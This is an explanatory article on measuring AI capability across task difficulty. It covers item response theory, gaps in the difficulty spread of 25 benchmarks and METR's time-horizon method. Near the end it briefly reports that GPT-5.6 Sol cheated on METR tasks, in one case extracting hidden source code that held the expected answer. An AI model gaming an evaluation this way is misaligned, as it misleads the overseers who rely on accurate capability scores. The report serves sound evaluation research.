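# Testing AI capability across a range of task difficulty

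## What difficulty means, and what a score at one level can show

A capability test measures what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. A tester gives the system a set of tasks, scores each result and usually reports the share it got right. Developers use the scores to compare models and follow progress, and both developers and regulators use them to judge whether a system is safe to release. AI researchers have taken much of their vocabulary from educational testing. An item is any question, problem or task that a test taker faces (Livingston, *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*, 2020). A battery is a set of items or tests used together to measure one or more abilities.

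The same system can score very differently depending on how difficult the test items are. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, the same model at the same setting scored 19%. Both figures come from *Interpreting ECI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI. People who saw only one of these scores could reach opposite conclusions about whether the model is good at mathematics.

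### Capability and performance

Capability is what a system can do, and performance is what it did on a particular test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists factors that can make the two differ, including the wording of the prompt, the tools the system may use, its settings and the budget for its answers.

Cognitive scientists have distinguished "competence" from "performance" since the linguist Noam Chomsky did so in 1965, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines. A student can do well on a test by cheating, or know the subject but do badly because of panic. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), which gives both examples, adds that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost only to explain away good scores. Bad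 scores deserve the same suspicion, since a model can fail a test despite having the competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a false-belief test, which checks whether a test taker can keep track of what someone else wrongly believes. A model that hasn't been tuned to follow instructions may fail to answer in the right format, but the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers may show that it has the competence.

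The computing budget is a well-measured case. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six leading models on five benchmarks with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. These budgets were ten to a thousand times the usual size, and the models could also resubmit answers. Scores kept rising well past the usual budgets on FrontierMath, on a test of command-line work and on a large exam of expert questions, but rose less on other benchmarks. In half of the runs, the model learned whether each submission was correct. A user with an unsolved problem could not provide that feedback, so the best scores from those runs are somewhat inflated.

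Tight token budgets lower scores most on the hardest tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), the best models working under a cap of 2.5 million tokens had an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours. Raising the cap to 50 million tokens increased that length to about 14 hours.

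Elicitation is the prompting, tools and tuning that testers use to bring out what a system can do. AISI cites research estimating that good elicitation improves performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that, because so much depends on prompts and examples, it is very hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous.

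Suppose, though, that elicitation is perfect. A score from a single level of difficulty can still mislead, for reasons that are purely statistical.

### Difficulty and the success curve

Difficulty is how hard an item is on a stated scale, which may be the time a skilled person needs, a level in a written rubric, or the failure rate of a pool of models. A plain failure rate depends on which models are in the pool, so an item that half of a weak pool fails may well be easier than one that a third of a strong pool fails. Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, argue that an item's difficulty should reflect how capable the failing models are as well as how many of them fail.

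A system's success curve plots its chance of success against the difficulty of the items. The curve normally starts near 100% on easy items, drops through a middle range and ends near zero on hard ones. A small difference in ability makes much difference to the score only in the middle range. When nearly all the items are too hard for a system, its score is at the bottom of the scale whatever its exact ability. This is called a floor effect, and the equivalent at the top of the scale, when nearly all the items are too easy, is called a ceiling effect. A test is saturated once the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

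Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, gives the curve a formula. The simplest version is the one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

P is the chance that the system solves the item. It depends only on the gap between the system's ability and the item's difficulty, which lie on the same scale. When they are equal, P is one half, and each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. The scale has no natural zero, so a difficulty of 4 can be interpreted only relative to the systems' abilities. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) defines "ability" as performance within one benchmark's domain under one testing protocol, and warns against reading it as general intelligence.

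Items can also differ in discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The two-parameter model adds a number a for it:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

When a = 1, this reduces to the one-parameter model. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) explains that multiple-choice tests may need another parameter for lucky guesses. If each question has four equally plausible options, a system that knows nothing gets about 25%. That is the test's floor, so a score of 27% is a floor score.

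In practice, a program has to estimate ability from the answers. In the one-parameter model, it finds the ability at which the predicted number of correct answers equals the actual number. In the two-parameter model, items with high discrimination count for more. Baker (2001), in *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, works through an example with three items at difficulties −1, 0 and 1. The test taker gets the easiest and the hardest right and the middle one wrong. The estimate is about 0.3 with a standard error of 1.23, so three answers leave the ability very uncertain.

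Item information measures how much a single answer narrows the ability estimate. In the one-parameter model it equals P(1−P), where P is the probability of a correct answer. It is largest, at 0.25, when P is one half, and shrinks towards zero as P approaches 0 or 1. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all the items.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) gives an item's information in the two-parameter model as a²P(1−P), with a maximum of a²/4. Items with a higher a therefore provide more information, but only about models whose ability is close to the item's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, an item with a = 2 provides four times as much information as an item with a = 1. When ability and difficulty are four units apart, it provides about a thirteenth as much as the a = 1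 item does at the same distance. Epoch AI similarly observes that benchmarks with steep curves saturate quickly, while those with shallow curves separate models over a wider range.

### Two systems, three tests

If system A has ability 0 and system B has ability 2, B's odds of success on any item are about seven times A's. When each system takes 100 items, all of the same difficulty and with a = 1, the one-parameter model predicts the following.

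| Difficulty of all 100 items | A: expected score | A: standard error of ability | B: expected score | B: standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 98% | 0.75 | 99.8% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.23 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.75 | 12% | 0.31 |

A scores only 2% on the hard test in the bottom row, but it solves half of the items at difficulty 0 and nearly all of those at −4. The hard test alone would make A look incapable and B look weak. Reading the percentage as the ability is a mistake. Baker points out that an easy test and a hard test give the same ability estimate on average, if the model holds and all the items measure the same thing on the same scale.

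That holds only on average, and a single estimate of ability is much less precise on the hard test. At P = 0.5, 100 items give a standard error of 0.2. At A's 0.018 on the hard test, 100 items give a standard error of about 0.75, and the tester would need roughly 1,400 such items to reduce it to 0.2.

A score of zero or a perfect score gives no finite estimate of ability, because the best-fitting value is minus infinity for zero and plus infinity for a perfect score. A has about a one-in-six chance of getting all 100 hard items wrong. In a small example from Baker, 16 test takers sat three tests of ten items each. The program could not estimate ability for four of them on the hard test, two on the easy test and one on the test whose difficulty suited the group.

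A score of zero does set an upper limit on a system's true success rate. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a standard approximation in which a system that fails all n tries probably has a true success rate below 3/n, with 95% confidence, or 2.3% for 128 tries. For 100 items at difficulty 4, the limit is 3%, which corresponds to an ability of about 0.5. But a zero on those items is compatible with both an ability of 0.5, at which a system solves more than 60% of items at difficulty 0, and an ability of −5, at which it solves fewer than 1% of them.

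The easy test in the top row has the opposite problem, in that it makes A and B look alike. The model predicts 98.2 correct answers for A and 99.8 for B, and luck alone moves the difference between them by about 1.4 answers. B gets a perfect score nearly four times in five. (This far out, the standard error of 2.0 is itself only a rough guide.)

How well a test separates two systems depends on where their abilities lie relative to the difficulty of its items, so it doesn't follow that hard tests in general understate systems or that easy tests in general hide gaps. The hard test separates A and B fairly well, since luck seldom produces a gap as large as 12 against 2. It would not separate a weaker pair. Systems with abilities of −2 and 0 would score 0.2% and 2% on it, bunched near 0% as A and B are bunched near 100% on the easy test. On items of difficulty 1, midway between the abilities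 of A and B, the two score 27% and 73%, and the gap in ability is more than six times its standard error.

Real benchmarks lose precision near the top in the same way. Ihle and Bynke (2026), in *A benchmark is a sensor*, estimated how precisely a benchmark score determines a model's position on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath determined the position to within about 0.75 points, but a score of 95% only to within about 4. They assumed that scores scatter equally at every level, which they say is a poor fit near the extremes, where the real scatter tends to be smaller. The figure of 4 is therefore probably too high, though precision probably does fall near the top.

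### One level or many

A tester with a fixed number of items has to trade precision at one level against coverage of many. For example, a tester with 100 items could use them all at difficulty 0, or use 20 at each of difficulties −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4.

| True ability | Standard error, all items at difficulty 0 | Standard error, items at five levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
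| 4 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 0.63 |

The five-level test is never as precise as the single-level test at its best. It would need about 250 items across the five levels to reach a standard error of 0.20 for a system at ability 0. But it gives usable ability estimates for systems that the single-level test can barely measure, including systems that do not exist yet. That usually makes it the better choice for following AI progress over several years.

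Adding more items eases the trade-off. So does choosing items to suit each system as the test proceeds, because fewer of them are wasted. In the 5,255-item battery that *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examines, for example, many items contribute little information about any given model.

A single level is the right choice when only one threshold matters. Testers in education call a test like this a screening test. Baker builds one for a school that wants to give remedial teaching to every student with an ability below −1. The first version has ten items with difficulties spread between −1.8 and 0. To improve it, Baker moves the difficulties closer to −1 and picks items with higher discrimination. It doesn't matter how well the test measures the brightest students, since none of them needs the teaching.

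The same reasoning applies to a developer who only has to know whether a system has crossed some line. If the line is at 4 and all 100 items have difficulty 4, a system close to the line gets a standard error of 0.2, so the estimate is most precise where the decision is hardest. System A, with an ability of 0, gets a standard error of 0.75, but it is so far below 4 that the imprecision doesn't matter, and even a score of zero would settle the question. The drawback is that the developer won't know how far below the line a system is or how quickly its successors are approaching it. The result also depends on good elicitation, because too small a token budget lowers the score just as a real lack of ability does, and could falsely reassure the developer.

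### Four things that can peak in the middle

Difficulty affects at least four quantities in different ways, and the common claim that moderate challenge is best, for tests and learners alike, conflates them. An item gives the most information about a system when the system succeeds on it about half the time. This follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on how the system feels or works. Learning may also peak there, because a learner who always or never solves a problem has little to gain from another try. An AI system's effort, measured by what it uses, such as tokens, steps and retries, may rise as items get harder and then drop when they are beyond its ability. Its success rate normally only falls as difficulty rises.

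The formulas have this last fact built in, because success depends on ability minus difficulty. For a given system, any increase in difficulty lowers P. The textbook chapter *The “New Psychometrics”* contrasts this with attitude questionnaires, where the chance of agreeing with a statement depends on the person's distance from it in either direction. A political moderate rejects both radical and reactionary statements and is most likely to agree with those in between. Ability items have no such peak, because being very good at arithmetic does not make someone less likely to multiply seven by eight correctly.

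If a system's reported success peaks at middle difficulty, one possibility is that it really fails easy items, which can happen for mundane reasons. The answer key may be wrong. Hofmann and colleagues found that many items with low discrimination carried the wrong label. The difficulty scale may also not fit the system. A language model can fail an item that takes a person ten seconds and easily solve one that takes an hour, so a curve over human working time may have bumps that don't show how the model responds to challenge itself. Difficulties estimated from model results share this limit, because models differ systematically in which items they do well on. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) addresses this by giving each model and each item a position on a map as well as a number on the scale. A model does better on items close to it on the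 map than its overall ability would suggest.

The other possibility is that success keeps falling as difficulty rises, but falls less than the curve predicts in the middle. Suppose a system takes 100 items at each of three difficulty levels, and the one-parameter model estimates its ability at 0.

| Difficulty | Predicted score | Actual score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 82% | −6 |
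| 0 | 50% | 60% | +10 |
| 2 | 12% | 8% | −4 |

The peak is in the last column, not in the actual scores, which drop from 82% to 8%. That column adds up to zero because the program set the ability estimate so that the predicted total equals the actual total. A surplus in the middle must therefore come with a deficit somewhere else. These figures are not enough to tell whether the system did unusually well on the medium-difficulty items or unusually badly on the easy and hard ones. To find out, a tester would need a second estimate of the system's ability from other items, or a change in conditions that affects only one level.

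## Twenty-five benchmarks examined for gaps in difficulty

Most benchmarks contain items of varying difficulty, but few spread them evenly across the range. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun and colleagues worked out how an uneven spread can affect a score. They then measured the spread in 25 popular benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, science, logic, medicine, instruction-following and agent work.

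### A score is an average over the difficulties a test contains

Put every item's difficulty, z, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let s(z) be a model's success curve. On a benchmark of n items, the model's expected score is

S = (1/n) × [s(z₁) + s(z₂) + … + s(zₙ)]

Each item counts equally, so a difficulty range with many items has a lot of weight in the score and a range with no items has none, even if nobody chose those weights.

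Suppose model P solves 85% of easy items and 50% of hard ones, and model Q solves 92% and 30%. On a benchmark with nine easy items for every hard one, Q leads by 86% to 82%. With equal numbers of each, P leads by 68% to 61%. Sun and colleagues call this problem measure mismatch, meaning that the benchmark weights difficulties differently from how the tester would want.

The benchmarks' other problem is the coverage gap, a range of difficulty with no items in it. If training improves a model only within that range, the score doesn't change, and a developer may abandon a training run that was working.

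### Distance from a target

To measure mismatch, the tester first chooses a target distribution, μ, the mix of difficulties the test should have. The 1-Wasserstein distance, W, is the average distance the items' weight would have to move along the scale to turn the benchmark's distribution into the target. If every item sits at 0.5 and the target is uniform, the weight has to move distances spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, so W = 0.25.

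W limits how misleading a comparison can be. Let Δ(z) be one model's lead over another at difficulty z, D_B its average over the benchmark's items, and D_μ its average under the target. If Δ changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, then

|D_B − D_μ| ≤ L × W

When the true lead D_μ is larger than L × W, the benchmark always ranks the two models correctly. For the test with every item at difficulty 0.5, and L = 1, the observed lead can be wrong by up to 25 percentage points. The error is this large if the models tie at difficulty 0.5 and one model's lead grows steadily in both directions, reaching 50 points at each end of the scale. The test then shows a tie, although the average lead is 25 points.

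Running the test more times reduces the error from random variation but leaves L × W unchanged. With k runs of each of the n items, random variation adds √(2 ln(2/δ) / (nk)) to the bound, which then holds with probability 1 − δ. For 30 items run 32 times each, that term is about 9 points at 95% confidence.

What should the target be? A tester who knows which difficulties matter should weight those. For a tester who doesn't, Sun and colleagues prove that the uniform distribution is the safest choice. They assume that only the average of Δ over the whole scale is known, call it ρ, and let an adversary decide where on the scale the differences fall. The worst result the adversary can produce under a target μ is

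V(μ) = the lowest possible value of ∫ Δ(z) dμ(z), over all Δ with average ρ

The highest V any target can reach is ρ, and only the uniform target reaches it. For example, a model that leads by 40 points on the harder half of the scale and ties on the easier half has an average lead of 20 points. A target with three quarters of its weight on the easier half would reduce that to 10. The uniform target gives 20 whichever half the lead is on.

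This theorem is about targets and doesn't by itself favour an evenly spread benchmark. An adversary with that much freedom could reverse Δ at exactly the items' difficulties, so V is −1, the worst possible value, for every finite set of items. Spacing items evenly helps only if leads change fairly smoothly with difficulty, which the bound assumes through L.

### The largest gap

Sun and colleagues measure coverage by G, the largest distance between neighbouring difficulties, counting 0 and 1 as end points. Suppose a model improves by at least some fixed amount throughout a difficulty interval of width w. A tester runs each item k times before and after the improvement, and applies a statistical test with false-alarm rate α. The best chance of detection that the tester can guarantee is as follows.

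- If w ≤ G, it is α, for every k.
- If w > G, it approaches 1 as k grows.

If a model improves only within a range of difficulty no wider than the largest gap between items, that range can fall entirely inside the gap. The improvement then does not affect performance on any item. A tester with a 5% false-alarm rate would report progress 5% of the time, just as for a model that had not improved. A wider range must contain at least one item, and running that item enough times will reveal the improvement.

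The test with every item at difficulty 0.5 has two gaps, each 0.5 wide. A model could improve across the whole harder half of the scale, and the test might not show it, however many times it was repeated.

### Results for the 25 benchmarks

For 21 of the benchmarks, Sun and colleagues estimated difficulty by running 12 open models with 1.7 to 397 billion parameters. They divided a public leaderboard into ten tiers, picked one model at random from each, and added one more each from the top and bottom. Each model attempted each item 4 to 32 times. The other four test agents, and for those they used published results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers 15 to 66 systems per benchmark with one attempt per task.

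They fitted the one-parameter model, adding a fixed allowance for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and then rescaled each benchmark so that its easiest item was at 0 and its hardest at 1. This model did better than the two-parameter one on 21 of the 25 benchmarks under a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. The four exceptions include AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25, which have three of the four largest gaps. They kept the simpler model because the two-parameter fits had numerical problems on those benchmarks.

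Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a distance from uniform of at least 0.10, and eight had a gap of at least a tenth of the range. Only HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, had both.

| Benchmark | Items | Distance from uniform | Largest gap | Five largest gaps together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.502 |
| AIME25 | 30 | 0.079 | 0.158 | 0.492 |
| AIME26 | 30 | 0.085 | 0.119 | 0.507 |
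| AMC23 (an easier mathematics competition) | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 | 0.539 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.423 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 | 0.175 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 | 0.175 |
| All items at 0.5 | any | 0.250 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

Developers often use the AIME sets to follow training, but five gaps take up about half the difficulty scale in these sets. Much of this is due to the sets' small size. Thirty difficulties drawn at random from a uniform distribution would have a largest gap of about 0.14 on average, so AIME26's largest gap of 0.119 is not unusual. HumanEval's largest gap, 0.165, is nearly five times the average for 164 random draws. Sun and colleagues point out, though, that a gap can hide progress whatever the gap's cause.

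The count of eight is slightly uncertain, because error in the difficulty estimates gives the largest gap a standard deviation of 0.017 to 0.041, and three of the eight benchmarks are within 0.03 of the cut-off.

### Filling gaps with rewritten items

Sun and colleagues propose BenchFill, which uses a language model to write items for the middle of a gap. The model takes the four existing items closest to the target difficulty and rewrites each into four variants, using up to 16 nearby items and their difficulties as a guide. A second model checks the answers. The original 12 models then attempt every valid variant, and their results are used to estimate its difficulty, with the models' abilities fixed at the earlier estimates. The variants join the pool of possible starting items, and the cycle repeats for up to eight rounds, stopping early if a variant's difficulty is within 0.01 of the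 target. At least three human experts check the selected variant.

One AIME25 problem, with a difficulty of 0.750, is to find the expected number of regions when 25 random chords join different quarters of a disk. BenchFill changed it to eight chords and two half-disks. The new problem had a difficulty of 0.674, against a target of 0.671.

On eight benchmarks, adding three items reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 33% on average. Perfectly placed items would have reduced it by 35%. A baseline with the same number of rewrites, but with randomly chosen starting items and no feedback, reduced it by 18%.

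Sun and colleagues also tested whether filling a gap helps detect progress. They lightly fine-tuned three models, each to improve around a gap in one of the AIME sets, and ran every item 32 times before and after. On the original 30 items, the average score rose by 0.1, 1.0 and 0.2 points, none of them statistically significant. With one BenchFill item added, the gains were 2.4, 3.7 and 3.4 points, all significant. With one baseline item added instead, no gain was significant.

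The averages imply that successes on the added item rose by 23, 27 and 32 out of 32. On AIME26, the model went from never solving the new problem to always solving it, while its results on the other 30 problems barely changed. The original test therefore missed an improvement, but one item can't show whether the model got better across a band of difficulty or only at that kind of problem.

### Whose difficulty?

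All these figures depend on the 12 models that supplied the difficulties, but removing any one model changed little. The new difficulties correlated with the old at an average of 0.97 or more for every benchmark, and the lowest single correlation was 0.91. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, found similar stability in a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Difficulties from two random halves of a pool of 1,000 open models correlated at 0.992.

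Random halves of one pool are much alike, however, and a different pool can give different results. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, looked for items on which generally stronger models do not succeed more often. They flagged 4% of items in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using six models from one family, and 28% using six from several families. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* also compared translations of the same mathematics problems and found that their difficulties in the two-parameter model had an average rank correlation of only 0.48 between languages.

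Sun and colleagues want a difficulty estimate to take into account which AI models fail an item, but the one-parameter model can't do this within a single benchmark. If every AI model attempts every item equally often and there is no guessing, the one-parameter model ranks items in exactly the order of their failure rates and changes only the spacing between them.

Each benchmark's difficulties are rescaled to run from its own easiest item to its hardest, so a test whose items all lie in a narrow band can look perfectly spread. Neither measure can therefore detect a floor or ceiling effect. MATH-500 has no gap above 0.06, yet *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) puts it in the highest band of saturation among leading models. A test with items at only one difficulty can't be rescaled, so the 0.25 and 0.5 in the table's last row require a scale set independently of the test.

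Some items are also hard for the wrong reason. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) describes task authors who start with a prompt that works and delete words until models fail. A wrong answer key can also make an item look hard. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) explains that when strong models keep missing the official answer, simpler item response models treat the item as very difficult or poorly discriminating. Land and Bikel's method tests whether an item's results fit better if success tends towards 100% or towards zero as ability rises. Using 114 models and seven benchmarks, they found that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items were mislabelled. A benchmark may therefore seem to cover the hard end of the scale when its items there are faulty.

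### Worst cases and the single scale

The theorems describe worst cases that cannot occur under the one-parameter model. In that model, greater ability raises the success rate at every difficulty, so a gap cannot completely hide an improvement. The success curves of two AI systems also never cross, so reweighting can change the size of a lead but not which system leads. Rankings can flip and progress can go undetected only to the extent that real systems depart from the one-parameter model, which was used to measure the difficulties.

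*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compared tasks built from real-world records with tasks adapted from benchmarks. The adapted tasks were harder by 10.4 points on average, but the two sets of scores correlated at 0.99 across 24 entries.

In Sun and colleagues' data, the generally stronger of two models did worse on an item in 4% of comparisons on AIME24 and 25% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With every pool they tried, Hu and colleagues flagged about half or more of the GPQA items they analysed. GPQA-Diamond passes both of Sun and colleagues' checks, but a single number may not describe the difficulty of many of its items well.

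*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that a single scale may be enough to measure the ability of language models, since they all learn mainly by predicting internet text. Evidence from tests of knowledge mostly supports this. Paquin and Jain estimate a correlation of 0.965 between ability in science and mathematics and ability in other subjects, which is high but reliably below 1. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) found one dominant factor in part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, although rankings varied between subjects somewhat more than one factor predicts.

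Safety tests may be different. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found that one dimension could not adequately describe responses to HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Sun and colleagues tried models with two and three dimensions, but most of the fits did not produce stable estimates, so their data don't show how many dimensions are needed.

### Which distribution to aim for

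A uniform spread gives each difficulty equal weight, but it may not resemble the work people want done. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) gives the example of a coding benchmark full of small fixes in one place, which would under-represent jobs that involve searching a large codebase. The overall solve rate wouldn't reveal this. A tester who wants to predict usefulness at work should match the mix of difficulties in that work, even if it is lopsided.

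Sun and colleagues offer some evidence for a uniform spread of difficulty as a default. They pruned eight mathematics benchmarks towards that spread and compared each one's ranking of the 12 models with the ranking from the other seven. The average rank correlation rose from 0.89 to 0.93, while random pruning left it at about 0.90. More than half of the gain came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, whose correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.79. Three of the eight didn't improve.

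A narrow spread of difficulty can be better when the goal is only to rank agents. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) kept only the tasks solved in 30–70% of earlier attempts. This cut the number of tasks by 44–70% and largely preserved the ranking. Scores were much harder to predict from small subsets than rankings were, especially for agents that use the underlying model in a new way. The rule also needs enough medium-difficulty tasks, and one of the paper's eight benchmarks had only four.

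A test built from tasks that half of today's agents solve will soon be outdated, because their successors will find those tasks easy. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that items able to separate the leading models cost more to write as those models improve. Even a very hard test can have too few such items. In the part of Humanity's Last Exam that Sharma and colleagues studied, all 29 models failed 85 of the 513 questions. The rest measured middling models most precisely and the two or three strongest much less precisely.

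## METR's time horizon: grading tasks by how long people take

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, grades tasks by how long they take people. Unlike difficulties estimated from model results, these times don't depend on which models are tested, and they have a natural unit, since readers already know roughly what an hour of work is. For each AI system, METR reports a time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that the system has a predicted 50% chance of completing. It also publishes horizons for an 80% chance.

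METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, not an AI. AI agents (models that use tools and work in steps) are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

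### Building the scale

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put together 170 tasks from three sets.

| Set | Tasks | Human working time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps in a programmer's work |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Software, machine learning and cybersecurity |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Research engineering in machine learning |

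One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A task of just under an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run up to 30 times faster by writing code for graphics chips. A program scores every task.

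To get the human times, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and asked them to work as fast as they could, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in one hour and in four hours give a length of two hours. Only about half of the attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded (286 of 558). For 21 HCAST tasks without usable times, researchers estimated the length themselves. RE-Bench tasks instead all have a fixed length of eight hours, and the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

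The people METR timed were new to each task. Kwa and colleagues also timed some fixes to METR's own code, and contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents' success rates on those fixes matched the rates predicted from the contractors' times and were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

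### From success rates to a horizon

Each agent attempts each task about eight times, and a program then fits a success curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon and b is the slope per doubling of length. This is close to the two-parameter model of item response theory, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. But the difficulties come from how long people take instead of the pattern of right and wrong answers, and the slope varies by agent instead of by item. Some tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so the program weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of its family's size.

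P is 80% when the odds are four to one, which means b × log₂(h/t) equals ln 4, or about 1.386. The 80% horizon is therefore h divided by 2^(1.386/b).

For an agent with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and an illustrative slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 1.386/0.6 = 2.31 halvings below 120 minutes, or about 24 minutes.

| Human working time | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
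| Predicted success | 86% | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

The slope is shallow, so an agent with a two-hour horizon should complete nearly a quarter of eight-hour tasks and fail about one in seven 15-minute tasks. The illustrative slope is realistic, because Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes of about 0.54 to 0.69.

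OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds on these tasks, and its o3, from 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months. Kwa and colleagues trust this rate more than any single model's horizon, because if the suite contains some tasks that are unusually easy for their length, those tasks lengthen every model's horizon. That changes the level of the trend much more than its slope.

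### Models outgrow the suite

In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of the suite, which added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of those, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

The horizons of existing models moved, some of them a long way.

| Model | Original suite | Version 1.1 | Change |
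|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

The models had not changed. METR had also switched testing software, but three models that it ran on the new tasks with both the old and new software got nearly the same horizons (116 and 119 minutes for o3). Most of the change therefore came from the new mix of tasks and from random variation between runs. Older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for selecting them. Scores converted into hours still depend on the mix of items, as Sun and colleagues found with ordinary benchmarks.

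The extra long tasks made estimates for the strongest models more precise. In version 1.1, the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But the interval was wide again for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

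The upper end of the interval is much further from 12 hours than the lower end because of a ceiling effect. Estimating a horizon requires tasks that the agent mostly completes and tasks that it mostly fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which was good evidence against a horizon of two hours, but there were few failures to provide evidence against one of 50 hours. METR calculates its intervals by redrawing the tasks at random many times and refitting the curve to each draw. When a draw leaves out several of the long tasks that the agent failed, the fitted curve crosses 50% far beyond the length of the longest task.

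Near the ceiling, estimates also depend more on how the tester fits the curve. METR (2026) gave an example in a March note on its modelling assumptions. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, on which the curve predicts near-certain success. Such failures strongly affect the fit, flattening the whole curve so that it crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

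METR had also found that its method mistakenly penalized steep slopes. Correcting this shortened the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. But METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often making the estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. In June, when METR (2026) began to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts, a problem that longer tasks alone would not solve. In September, METR (2026) tested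 the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget and a set of exercises in conceptual reasoning.

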